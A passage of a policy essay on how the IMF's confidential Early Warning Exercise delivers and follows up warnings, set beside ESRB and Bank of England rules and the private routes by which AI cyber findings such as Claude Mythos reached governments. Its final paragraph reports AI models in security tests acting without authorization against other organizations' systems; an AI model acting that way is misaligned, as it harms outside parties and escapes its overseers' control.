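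A warning can also fail to come true because somebody acted on it. In the earlier illustration, action by officials lowers the chance of a crisis from 5 percent to 3 percent. If they ignore all 20 warnings, there is a 36 percent chance that no crisis follows any of them. That chance rises to 44 percent if they act on half the warnings and 54 percent if they act on all of them. The more the exercise helped prevent crises, the less accurate it would look. The IMF can fairly use this to explain any single warning that didn't come true, but to explain all of them this way, it would have to show that governments acted.

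Zettelmeyer suggests a partial way around these problems. When a shock arrives, an evaluator can test whether it causes the damage the warning described. In 2015 and 2016 investors stopped sending money to emerging markets, on a scale comparable to 2008 and 2009. The stability report's analysis suggested this would cause havoc in countries whose companies had borrowed heavily in foreign currency. Several had recessions, but apart from outliers such as Venezuela there were no outright debt crises.

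The report may have exaggerated the danger, or governments may have built up enough reserves and capital to withstand it. Zettelmeyer thinks the warning was reasonable given the information available, and he wanted the IMF to find out why the crises hadn't happened. To run this type of test, an evaluator needs to know exactly what damage the team expected. For the confidential warnings, only the storyboards can show that.

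### What an outsider can verify

The April 2013 case is the only one that outsiders can check in any detail. The published reports from that month are still available, the turmoil is documented, and two evaluators, writing four years apart, describe what the team told ministers. Outsiders can't see how likely the team thought the shock was, or whether "medium-term" meant one year or five. For the other four specific warnings, they have only a subject and a date from one person who read the storyboards.

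Three more Dutch reports to parliament also leave the exercise out. Dijsselbloem's letter covers the October 2015 meetings, which included one of the sessions whose topic nobody has disclosed. Hoekstra's letter on October 2018 lists trade conflict, a sudden tightening of credit, political uncertainty and high debt among the risks the IMF saw, and any of these might have been the subject of the closed session. Heinen (2026), in *Verslag van de Voorjaarsvergadering 2026 van het IMF en de ministeriële vergaderingen*, reports much discussion of possibly overvalued AI companies and the financial ties between them.

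Since 2018 no evaluator seems to have published anything on whether the warnings were right. The IMF could allow a better check without releasing any slides. For each warning, the team would have to write down what might happen, over what period and roughly how likely it was. The IEO could then count the hits, the false alarms and the events the team never mentioned, and publish the totals.

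## Getting action and answering for inaction

Suppose the IMF and FSB warn ministers in October about the pension funds from the earlier example, and a finance minister recognizes her country in the description. The funds need to hold more cash. She probably can't order that herself, because in many countries a separate regulator supervises pensions, and its head isn't at the meeting. She has to remember a fairly technical argument she heard once, explain it to her officials without slides, and get one of them to take it to the regulator. The regulator's staff then have to agree with her and put the work ahead of their other plans for the winter.

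### Where the warning stops

Brooks and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the exercise defeats its purpose unless ministers understand the warning, remember it and convey it to policymakers at home. Robinson found that they often failed to convey it. Many policymakers told him that they felt poorly informed about the exercise and got little feedback from their ministers and governors, even when those officials had attended. Zettelmeyer found in 2018 that this was still true.

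IMF staff partly blamed the timetable for ministers not briefing their staff, because ministers have little time to do so during the meetings. That can't be the whole explanation, since they could do it afterward. They may also be taking the confidentiality seriously. The organizers won't report the discussion even to the IMF's own Executive Board, which gives ministers little encouragement to write a memo about it.

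The advance briefing for Executive Directors should be a backup, because a director's office can send the main messages home whatever the minister does. But senior officials in one major country didn't know the briefing existed.

Countries that share a seat are worse off. Robinson found that whoever attends for the group doesn't always debrief the other members, which is unsurprising, since a minister who doesn't brief her own officials is unlikely to brief a dozen other governments.

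Even if the message reaches officials at home, they will want to know what it is based on. Many national authorities described the IMF's risk models to Robinson as a "black box," and several people said they would take the IMF's advice more seriously if they understood the models. An official who hears about a warning secondhand, with no paper to consult, will struggle to persuade a skeptical regulator.

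The IMF could ask about the warning later, on its yearly visit to the country. But many senior IMF staff don't know what ministers heard either, so the economist leading the visit might meet the pension regulator and not think to raise it.

Nobody at the IMF has the job of checking whether the exercise's warnings lead to action. Staff told Robinson that they tend to treat each session as a one-off. They hope it will influence policy indirectly, but they make little attempt to follow up inside or outside the IMF.

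The IMF does include recommendations for follow-up in other confidential work. In the Vulnerability Exercise, staff rate individual countries, and since 2013 the note to management on the exercise has included recommendations on which countries to watch more closely and where to offer technical help. Those recommendations are easier to act on because management can carry them out by instructing its own staff.

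The IMF's yearly country reports show that staff can warn of a serious risk in writing and still not address it in their policy advice. Robinson examined 32 of these reports from the last quarter of 2013. Every one contained a table of risks, and three-quarters of the tables included policy options. But in the policy section, staff discussed only 72 percent of the most serious risks. In their final appraisal, they discussed 67 percent overall and 54 percent for low-income countries.

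A warning can easily get lost before anyone acts on it. The minister must understand it, remember it, and tell the right official, the official must take it to the regulator, and the regulator must act. If each of these five steps succeeds 70 percent of the time, an invented figure, the warning leads to action 17 percent of the time. Making any one step certain would raise this only to 24 percent.

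The earlier comparison between private and public warnings assumed that officials act on half of the private ones. If they act on only 17 percent, and the other assumptions are unchanged, publishing is better as long as its chance of starting a crisis is below about 1.5 percent, rather than 0.8 percent.

### A governor's question and a minister's speech

Robinson asked officials whether the exercise had directly influenced policy or led to further work in their own countries. It had run ten times by then, but very few officials could name a case. In the two cases he reports, a central bank governor asked his staff to look into what one of the risks meant for their country, and a finance minister used an idea from the exercise in a speech. Neither was a change in policy, though the governor's request could have led to one.

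The true number is probably higher than two. An official whose minister asks her to check how much cash the pension funds hold may not know that the question came from a closed session in Washington, so she couldn't mention it to an evaluator. Robinson acknowledges that poor communication may explain part of the result. IMF staff also told him that some policymakers' views on specific risks had noticeably changed after a session. The staff have an interest in believing this, but they meet these policymakers regularly and might well notice a change that others would miss.

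In a survey by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, over 90 percent of directors' offices that had a view called the presentations useful. This doesn't contradict Robinson, because a minister can find a session useful and do nothing about it. For example, it is useful for her to learn that three of her counterparts are worried about the same thing, even if no regulator ever hears about it.

The survey ratings are also too high to distinguish between IMF products. More than 90 percent of directors' offices found the Global Financial Stability Report useful too. If a closed session with ministers and a public report get about the same score, respondents may mainly have been expressing goodwill toward the IMF. Officials can also praise the exercise easily because attending it doesn't oblige them to do anything.

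To find out whether the warnings lead to action, an evaluator would have to identify which authorities could have reduced each danger, see what they did over the following year or two, and estimate what they would have done anyway. The last step is hard, but the limited number of seats might help. Where countries in a constituency take turns attending, the evaluator could compare how the same government treated new risks in years with and without a seat. Nobody seems to have tried this.

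The evidence for the public report's influence is also testimony, but it is more specific because people can say which parts of a public report mattered to them. Several European Union officials told Zettelmeyer and his colleagues that the report's views on euro area banks, and the way IMF management had expressed them, had an impact. The Independent Evaluation Office names the April 2016 discussion of those banks as particularly influential, along with others on asset managers, market liquidity and China's shadow banks.

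### Proposals to spread the message

Outsiders and evaluators have mostly suggested reforms that would get the message to more people. Robinson wanted the First Deputy Managing Director to brief the Executive Board after each session on the main lessons and on what the IMF and its members should do about them. Directors could then inform every country, including those without a seat, and IMF staff would also learn what had been said. He thought an exercise about unlikely events should sometimes require action, but not every time.

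Robinson also proposed a small unit, led by a very senior official, to coordinate all the IMF's work on global risks and run the exercise. He mainly wanted it to make the IMF's analysis more coherent, but a permanent unit, unlike the present ad hoc team, could also keep a list of past warnings and check a year later what had become of them. He considered inviting more people to the meeting, but noted that it was already large.

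Brooks and colleagues wanted the IMF and the FSB to publish a short summary of the main findings, either by itself or in the Global Financial Stability Report. They argued that the IMF's published reports influence mid-level and senior national officials, who would do most of the work if a government decided to act. People in the public and private sectors had told them that the danger of upsetting markets did not justify publishing nothing.

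Zettelmeyer suggested keeping the exercise confidential but repeating the presentation for other audiences. The leaders of the two teams could present it to ministers' deputies or other senior officials during the ministers' own session. The First Deputy Managing Director could give the full presentation to the IMF's division chiefs and country team leaders the week after. The extra session on financial risks that Zettelmeyer wanted could be added to the meeting that the IMFC's deputies already hold two or three weeks before their ministers meet.

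Involving deputies seems the most practical of the proposals. They are more likely than ministers to understand the details and to know which official to call, and they tend to stay in their jobs longer. But more people would know the content, so leaks would become more likely, and the IMF's departments might insist on checking it first. Zettelmeyer warned that reform would not be worthwhile if it made the presentations less fresh and provocative.

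In 2018 a group of eminent persons whom the G20 had appointed to review global financial governance asked for the Early Warning Exercise to "facilitate discussions about policy directions and concrete actions" to reduce the risks, according to the Independent Evaluation Office. As Towe notes, the G20 had asked in 2009 for reports on the actions needed as well as the risks, so the group was largely repeating the original request.

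None of these proposals would require ministers to report afterward what they had done. Robinson's proposed briefing comes closest, because directors would hear from management what their governments ought to do and might feel some pressure to respond.

### What the IMF changed

In reply to concerns about the exercise's limited reach, senior IMF staff pointed to the work agenda, reports, blogs and speeches that already drew on it. This reasonably answers the complaint that the analysis goes to waste, but not the complaint that governments fail to act, because the IMF produces everything on the list itself. Some national authorities saw no need for change because they thought the exercise was meant to produce an informed exchange of views among senior officials and already did so.

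The IMF doesn't seem to have adopted any of the main proposals. Four years after Robinson recommended a briefing for the Board after each session, Zettelmeyer still described the exercise as secret except for the briefing beforehand. Towe's 2024 account describes the same two presentations, twice a year. Neither institution has published a summary, and there is no public sign of a parallel session for deputies.

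The IMF also reviewed its surveillance as a whole in 2021 and made preparing for risks and uncertainty one of four priorities, but this doesn't appear to have changed what happens after the closed session.

Another such review began in 2026. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026), it follows criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, and was due before the October meetings in Bangkok. Mühleisen, a former head of the strategy department, which coordinates the early warning team's work, was one of the people calling for change. He argued in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* (2026) that the IMF already has the right tools and should use the review to show that it can give timely and specific advice. That title also fairly describes the exercise's problem, since Robinson thought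 the team's April 2013 warning was specific enough but reached too few people.

The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told the IMFC in Bangkok on October 17 that the IMF was "updating and upgrading" its surveillance, according to WAM's *Global economy weathered latest shocks better than expected* (2026). The work seemed to be still under way, and nothing public so far suggests that it will change the Early Warning Exercise.

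### Iceland's unrecorded warnings

When officials warn in private and nobody keeps an agreed record, it can be very hard to establish later who failed to act, as it was in Iceland after its banking collapse. By early 2008 the country's three largest banks had assets worth roughly nine times its annual output and depended heavily on foreign borrowing that they had to keep renewing.

On February 7, 2008, the governors of Iceland's central bank met Prime Minister Geir Haarde, the finance minister and the foreign minister. Davíð Oddsson, their chairman, had just returned from London, where bankers and rating agencies had told him they were worried about Iceland. He gave the ministers a very gloomy account. The minister responsible for banking was not there. Iceland's three largest banks failed within a few days of each other that October.

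Oddsson said afterward that the central bank had warned the government repeatedly. He claimed to have told it that summer that the banks had a zero percent chance of surviving, but there are no agreed minutes to confirm this. The financial stability assessment that the central bank published in May 2008 was much more reassuring. Anyone with only the public documents would have concluded that the central bank wasn't especially worried.

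Parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission in December 2008 and gave it the power to question witnesses and obtain documents despite bank secrecy. Its April 2010 report confirmed that the ministers had received serious warnings from February onward. It also described distrust between Oddsson, a former prime minister from Haarde's party, and the leaders of the other coalition party. This distrust probably made his warnings easier to dismiss as exaggeration or politics. A written analysis from the central bank's staff would have been harder to dismiss.

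The commission found Haarde and the finance minister negligent for failing to respond properly to the danger. It said the same of the banking minister, although his colleagues had left him out of the February meeting. It also found the head of the financial regulator and the three central bank governors negligent, the governors mainly for how they had handled requests for help from two of the banks.

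Parliament then voted, by 33 to 30, to prosecute Haarde alone, in a special court for ministers that had never sat before. In April 2012 the court acquitted him of failing to make the banks shrink, failing to get one bank's British savings accounts moved into a British subsidiary, and failing to ensure that an official group on financial stability produced results. It convicted him, by nine votes to six, of failing to hold the cabinet meetings that the constitution requires on an important matter, but imposed no punishment.

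The one charge that succeeded was probably the easiest to prove from documents, because a cabinet keeps a record of what it discusses. On the other three, the judges had to decide what the prime minister should have done with the information he had, and whether it would have helped.

Haarde's failure to tell the cabinet closely resembles what Robinson found among ministers who attend the Early Warning Exercise. A prime minister might reasonably fear that a cabinet discussion would leak and set off a run on the banks. But a warning kept from the cabinet can't lead to much action, because the ministers whose departments would have to act don't know about it.

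Iceland got partial answers only because the collapse was so severe that parliament gave investigators extraordinary powers. Most neglected warnings are followed by a smaller loss or none, and nobody holds an inquiry. Nor could any investigator compel finance ministers from dozens of countries to testify about what they heard in an IMF meeting.

### Secret warnings that still need an answer

European law shows that a government can be required to answer for its response to a confidential warning. At the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), central bank governors and financial supervisors from across the European Union look for dangers to the financial system. Its rules are in Regulation 1092/2010, which the EU adopted after the financial crisis.

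Under Article 16, the ESRB issues a warning when it identifies a significant risk. Where appropriate, it also recommends a response and sets a timetable for it. It sends confidential copies of its warnings and recommendations to the Council, where the member states' governments meet, and to the European Commission.

Under the "act or explain" rule in Article 17, those who receive an ESRB recommendation must report what they have done about it and justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it tells them and the Council in confidence.

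Under Article 18, the board decides case by case whether to publish a warning or recommendation, after giving the Council a chance to react. Publication needs two-thirds of the votes, and those who receive a published warning may publish their own views in reply. The governor of a country that is about to receive a warning can therefore argue and vote against publishing it, but can't stop it alone. This is a better arrangement than the FSB's no-objection procedure, under which a supervisor can object to a slide before ministers see it.

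The most useful feature of these rules is that a government must respond to a recommendation even if it is secret. It has to explain itself to the ESRB and to other governments, which can compare its explanation with what happens next. But this duty applies only to recommendations, so a country can ignore a warning that comes without one, just as it can ignore a warning from the Early Warning Exercise.

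The ESRB's work on housing shows how it can use warnings and recommendations together. In 2016 it published warnings to eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later it sent recommendations to six of them, which had to act or explain why they hadn't. The results were mixed. The ESRB wanted the Netherlands to lower its limit on the size of mortgages, but Dutch buyers can still borrow the full value of a home. A government with a good enough explanation can leave a risk in place for years, although legislators can at least read the explanation and disagree with it.

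The Bank of England relies more on publication. By law, it must publish a record of each meeting of its Financial Policy Committee within six weeks. The record must set out the committee's decisions, including decisions to do nothing, and summarize the reasons. The committee can delay publishing information if it thinks that releasing it immediately would be against the public interest. It can also make recommendations to the two main financial regulators on a "comply or explain" basis.

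In practice, the record summarizes the committee's arguments without attributing them. Evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests this is wise, because a summary gives members much less to worry about than a transcript.

Publication proved useful in a crisis much like the one in the pension fund example. In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee published a fairly reassuring assessment of whether pension funds and others could meet margin calls if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. In September 2022 yields on long-term British government bonds rose by more than that within days. Pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed yields up further, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

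Publishing the assessment did not prevent the crisis, but it allowed anyone to compare the scenario with what had happened and ask why the authorities had not tested a larger shock or pressed the funds to hold more cash. Parliamentary committees later questioned the authorities about the risk. If the committee had given its assessment only in a closed meeting, officials could have argued for months about what they had known.

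| Type of warning | What the public can read | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Early Warning Exercise | Nothing | Nobody |
| ESRB warning | The warning, if two-thirds of the votes favor publication | Nobody |
| ESRB recommendation | The recommendation, if two-thirds of the votes favor publication | Those who receive it must act or justify inaction |
| Financial Policy Committee recommendation to a regulator | A record within six weeks, except for passages held back in the public interest | The regulator must comply or explain |

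The IMF could not simply copy these rules, because it would have to get 191 members to accept a new obligation, whereas the ESRB acts under EU law and the Bank of England deals with regulators in one country. But IMF staff already visit most members every year. They could ask in confidence what a government had done about a warning that concerned it, then tell the Executive Board how many governments had answered. Some governments would refuse, as some already refuse to discuss sensitive risks.

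A duty to respond could also make the warnings worse. If every warning meant paperwork for the finance ministry, ministers would have a reason to lobby the IMF's team before the session, and the team might choose safer topics. The ESRB requires a response to its recommendations but not to its warnings, and the same distinction may help here. The team could keep presenting speculative ideas that nobody had to answer, and the IMF could ask for a response only when it was confident enough to recommend something specific.

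### Waiting for the archives

Historians will eventually be able to read some of what the IMF's team told ministers. The IMF generally opens Executive Board documents after three years and other papers after 20. The storyboards probably count as other papers, so those from the first session, in spring 2009, could be opened in 2029, and those from April 2013 in 2033. If staff classified them as secret or strictly confidential, the managing director would also have to agree to their release. To release confidential material from outside bodies, which might include the FSB's slides, the IMF needs the consent of whoever supplied it.

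Twenty years is too long to wait to hold anyone to account. Most of the ministers who attended the Bangkok meeting will have left politics by 2046, and the voters who might have judged them will have other concerns. The archives also can't show how ministers responded, because nobody takes formal minutes.

The Independent Evaluation Office can look much sooner. Its evaluators have already read the confidential presentations twice, and they published general findings without upsetting any markets. This is probably the best existing check on the exercise, but it depends on the office choosing to look. And because the office's job is to evaluate the IMF, it can find that a warning was clear and well argued but cannot require a finance minister to explain why she ignored it.

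In the office's most recent paper on financial surveillance, Towe (2024) examined how the IMF had expanded its financial work. None of the paper's four case studies covered the Early Warning Exercise, and Towe left the question of effectiveness to earlier evaluations. One lesson of the paper is that when the IMF takes on new responsibilities, it should set benchmarks in advance so that others can judge its performance. This lesson applies to the exercise too, and the IMF could start with the share of warnings for which at least one government reported a response within a year.

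## How AI findings already reach governments in private

An IMF economist can describe the danger in pension funds without helping anyone cause a crisis. AI testers often cannot describe their findings as safely. If they find that a model can break into a bank's payment software and they publish the method, criminals can use it too. Such a finding is hazardous, meaning that its details would help someone cause harm. Other findings are merely sensitive, because publishing them could hurt a company, a government or a market but would not give anyone a means of attack. A report that a company's safety team missed an obvious problem would be sensitive.

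Most of what ministers hear in the Early Warning Exercise is probably sensitive rather than hazardous. Governments already receive both sensitive and hazardous findings about AI, through a patchwork of arrangements that mostly bypass finance ministries.

### Two assessments without a secret part

The closest AI equivalents of the IMF's flagship reports rely on public evidence. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of existing research. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. They have about as much freedom as the IMF's early warning team, but their findings are public.

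The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, synthesize existing research on non-military AI and write a yearly summary for governments. The panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but these updates are poorly suited to confidential warnings because the sessions are open to every UN member.

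Neither body appears to have a confidential annex, a closed briefing on hazardous findings or a procedure for taking secret evidence. Readers can therefore check the sources, which nobody outside the meeting can do with the Early Warning Exercise. But if a company or a security agency withholds an important result, the experts can't properly use it until someone publishes it. Governments don't have to respond to either report.

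### Reports that go to one authority

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the institute has no power to block a release. Under the approach it set out in 2024, it publishes a selection of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also keeps details of its methods secret so that nobody can game the tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a published evaluation is short because the testers found little or because they withheld much of what they found.

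The EU relies more on legal duties. Under its AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must assess that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office a safety report on each of these models when they release it. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the material they receive, but it does not stop them from passing on warnings. The public gets at most a summary from the company.

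Article 90 of the Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at the European level. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to do either or explain why it hasn't. Governments that receive a recommendation from the ESRB must at least explain why they haven't acted on it. No alert seems to have become public, but this doesn't prove much yet, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026.

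California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. The European reports can easily miss these risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, the definition of an incident is narrow. For example, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured.

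Companies also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Governments are not parties to the agreement, so they depend on a member to tell them. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Neither government seems to have published rules on what it must report or how quickly, so for now the channel may be little more than a way to make contact.

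| Route | Who tells whom | What the public can read | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing | The institute tells the developer and British officials | Selected results | Nobody |
| EU model reports | Companies tell the AI Office | Summaries, in some cases | Companies, if the Commission uses its powers |
| EU qualified alerts | Independent scientists tell the AI Office | Nothing by right | Nobody, although the Commission may act |
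| California's SB 53 | Large developers tell the state | A yearly anonymized report on incidents, from 2027 | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies tell each other | Whatever members choose to publish | Nobody |
| US–China channel | The two governments tell each other | No published rules | No published rules |

### Who heard about Mythos, and when

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had a hazardous finding on its hands. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had discovered thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone with the model could look for more. Finance officials learned of this in roughly the following order:

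- Before April 7, Anthropic privately briefed senior US officials and consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.
- On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to the model. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of five large US banks at a private meeting.
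- By April 10, the press had reported the meeting, including in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).
- On April 15, representatives of the FSB's members discussed the model in Washington, where they were attending the IMF's Spring Meetings.
- On May 18, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the FSB's members. Its article appears in The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).

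American banks therefore had a warning from their own government almost six weeks before the first report that Anthropic would brief the FSB's members. Bailey, who chairs the FSB and runs the Bank of England, seems to have learned of the risk from the news. CNA's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* quotes him telling a New York audience that "I think it was last Friday, you wake up to find" that Anthropic may have cracked cyber risk "open." If he was speaking during the Spring Meetings, that Friday was April 10. The remark was offhand, and somebody at the Bank may have known earlier.

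Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, so he would be the natural person to present the FSB's half of that week's Early Warning Exercise. In Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*, he said the FSB would share what was available so that everybody had the right information. It was still collecting that information from its members, many of whom had little to offer. A better-designed closed session wouldn't have helped much, because the people giving the warning didn't yet have the facts.

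The IMF spoke publicly about the danger rather than waiting for a private channel. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said on television on April 12 that the world couldn't protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reported that fears about the model then dominated conversations at the Spring Meetings. Ministers almost certainly heard about the danger, but they mostly lacked the details they needed to judge how exposed their own banks were.

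### A briefing is not the same as access

A minister who hears that pension funds are short of cash knows roughly what to ask the regulator, but a bank told that Mythos can find hidden software flaws still doesn't know which ones it has. To fix them, the bank needs the model or someone who has used it on the same software.

About 40 organizations, most of them American, had that access by May. JPMorgan Chase was one, so it may have lost little when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, couldn't attend the Treasury meeting. British banks gained access in April, according to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*. The European Commission was offered only high-level briefings, and the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely.

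This caution was fairly well justified. The FSB's members include China and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States and Britain. A detailed briefing on weaknesses in banks' defenses would give every government present something it could use for an attack, and the flaws were mostly in software that all of them run. A wide membership makes a warning about a sensitive finding more useful, but if the finding is hazardous, it also makes the warning more dangerous, because an official who is told about a flaw in order to defend against it could also exploit it.

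Countries whose regulators weren't invited can still be attacked. IMF officials wrote in May that emerging and developing countries might be especially exposed to attackers looking for weaker defenses. The FSB has members from only 24 countries and jurisdictions, though it also consults about 70 others through regional groups. At the October meetings in Bangkok, Anthropic named unequal access to defensive tools as a danger to the banking system, according to bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). That unequal access resulted partly from Anthropic's own decisions, for which the White House shared responsibility.

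The EU's model reports might not have closed the gap even if the Commission had already had its full powers. Companies must submit these reports when they put a model on the European market. A company that finds a model too dangerous to release widely may be able to say it hasn't put the model on the market, and the AI Office could then hear least about the models it most wants to know about. California's summaries of internal risk avoid this problem, but they go to a state emergency office.

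### A meeting without minutes

The White House economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed the Treasury meeting on television within days, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He said the officials had gone over the cyber risks to make sure the bankers knew about them. Little else is public about what the officials told the banks or asked them to do.

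In the Yale commentary, law student Ovais Rehman Shah says the meeting produced no written record. An outsider can't know that, since someone at the Treasury may have taken notes. But the bankers don't seem to have received a document, and Shah argues convincingly that this could cause them trouble.

If one of the five banks later suffers a serious breach, its shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring a red flag. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to maintain a system that catches warnings about major risks, and they must act on what it catches. No court has decided whether a spoken warning from the Treasury Secretary counts as a red flag. If the case went to trial, lawyers would have to reconstruct the warning from witnesses' memories, much as investigators in Iceland had to.

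Public companies must also disclose serious cyber risks to investors. A bank's lawyers would struggle to judge whether the warning required a new disclosure if only the chief executive had heard it. Officials may prefer it this way, because a court can order them to hand over a written record, and banks may treat it as a precedent. But the banks then decide for themselves what they were told, and the regulators can't correct them. (Shah wants the agencies to write a confidential summary next time.)

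### The same subject in public

The FSB warned publicly in two stages. In April, Bailey wrote to the G20's ministers and governors about three areas to watch: government bonds, asset valuations and private credit. The summary in Mondo Visione's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) doesn't list advanced AI among them. Bailey may well have drafted the letter before he knew about Mythos.

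Bailey's next letter gave AI much more prominence. He dated it August 28 and the FSB published it on August 31, so ministers could have seen it at most a few days before the public. The FSB's press release names no bank or software product (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models, and banks to make sure they could recover from an attack. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), he also told financial and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms."

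Journalists took his phrase "most immediate concern" to mean the greatest danger facing the financial system. But the phrase comes just after a passage on what advanced AI can do, so he may have meant only the most immediate of AI's dangers, without comparing them with other risks such as a bond market crash. A minister in a closed session could have asked him which he meant.

The letter is a useful comparison with the Treasury meeting because it covered the same subject and went to the likely audience for the Early Warning Exercise. Bailey described a severe shock and how it might spread through shared suppliers, without giving attackers any instructions. He could publish this because the general danger was sensitive but already widely discussed, and only the details of particular flaws were hazardous. The letter shares one weakness with the exercise, which is that recipients don't have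 to report what they did in response.

On December 10 and 11, 2025, the IMF held a workshop on AI with a group at the University of Virginia. According to the agenda for the *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), IMF staff could attend or watch the first day, but the second was by invitation only. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

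Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) published the lessons about four months later in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders had split into six groups, each of which took one of two scenarios. In both scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. In one, countries and companies adopt it slowly and unevenly, while in the other it spreads quickly and displaces many workers. The groups first worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing, then how governments would probably respond.

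In Barhoumi and colleagues' slow scenario, investors lose confidence in 2027, and companies that financed data centers with debt and shares come under financial strain. They also warn that governments could lose tax revenue from wages just as they have to spend more on displaced workers. They recommend that supervisors watch borrowing, valuations and collateral in companies that depend heavily on AI. All this would be suitable material for the Early Warning Exercise.

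The published note lists ten institutions that took part, including the Federal Reserve Board and Google DeepMind, but no individual participants. Its disclaimer is much like the one in the Global Financial Stability Report. This combination of a closed discussion and public lessons is close to the compromise that seemed possible for the ministers' exercise.

It was an easier case, however, because the participants were discussing invented futures rather than a real bank's accounts, and no finance minister had to admit a weakness in front of colleagues. Nobody has published a comparison of the discussion with the note, so the note may still omit some of the sharper remarks.

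### Secrets that end with a repair

Security researchers have long handled dangerous flaws by telling the people who can fix them, keeping quiet during the repair, and then publishing the warning and the fix together. AI has recently tested this practice on a large scale.

In October 2026, developers released fixes for two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, a researcher found one of them with an OpenAI model, and the security company Wiz independently found both. OpenAI said that PHP's developers, technology companies and several governments had worked on the response for two months before anyone told the public.

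Early attack code began circulating almost at once. Governments and companies worked through the night to update their systems, as ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) reported, and some took websites offline. That is a good argument for the two months of silence, because an earlier warning would have started the same race between attackers and defenders before there was a fix to install. But Wiz's independent discovery of the flaw is an argument against waiting much longer, because an attacker could have found it too.

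A similar case followed in November. The startup Calif had used another OpenAI model to find flaws in Java, which most large American companies use. It reported them to Java's owner, Oracle, in October and worked with government agencies through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Oracle released a fix the following month, according to Business Standard's *Oracle's Java software faces major cyber threat, US agency issues warning*. The flaws again stayed secret for only weeks, but officials in the five countries knew about them before the public did.

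Encryption is harder to fix, because nobody can replace it everywhere in two months. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the systems and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Yet the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately described a "significant threat" and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

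Eight technology companies backed the US call to upgrade encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal," but that he couldn't give all the details yet, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

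If the agencies had said nothing, companies would have had less reason to hurry, but naming the weak systems might have told attackers where to look. The agencies could still have agreed on how serious the problem was before speaking. A partial warning leaves readers to guess at what was left out, and guessing is harder when a government describes the same discovery in two different tones.

### What happens without a deadline

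AI models can also cause incidents that a foreign government needs to hear about. According to Martin, by September 2026 models in security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had acted without authorization against other organizations' systems. A government whose systems are involved may not know about the incident until the company tells it.

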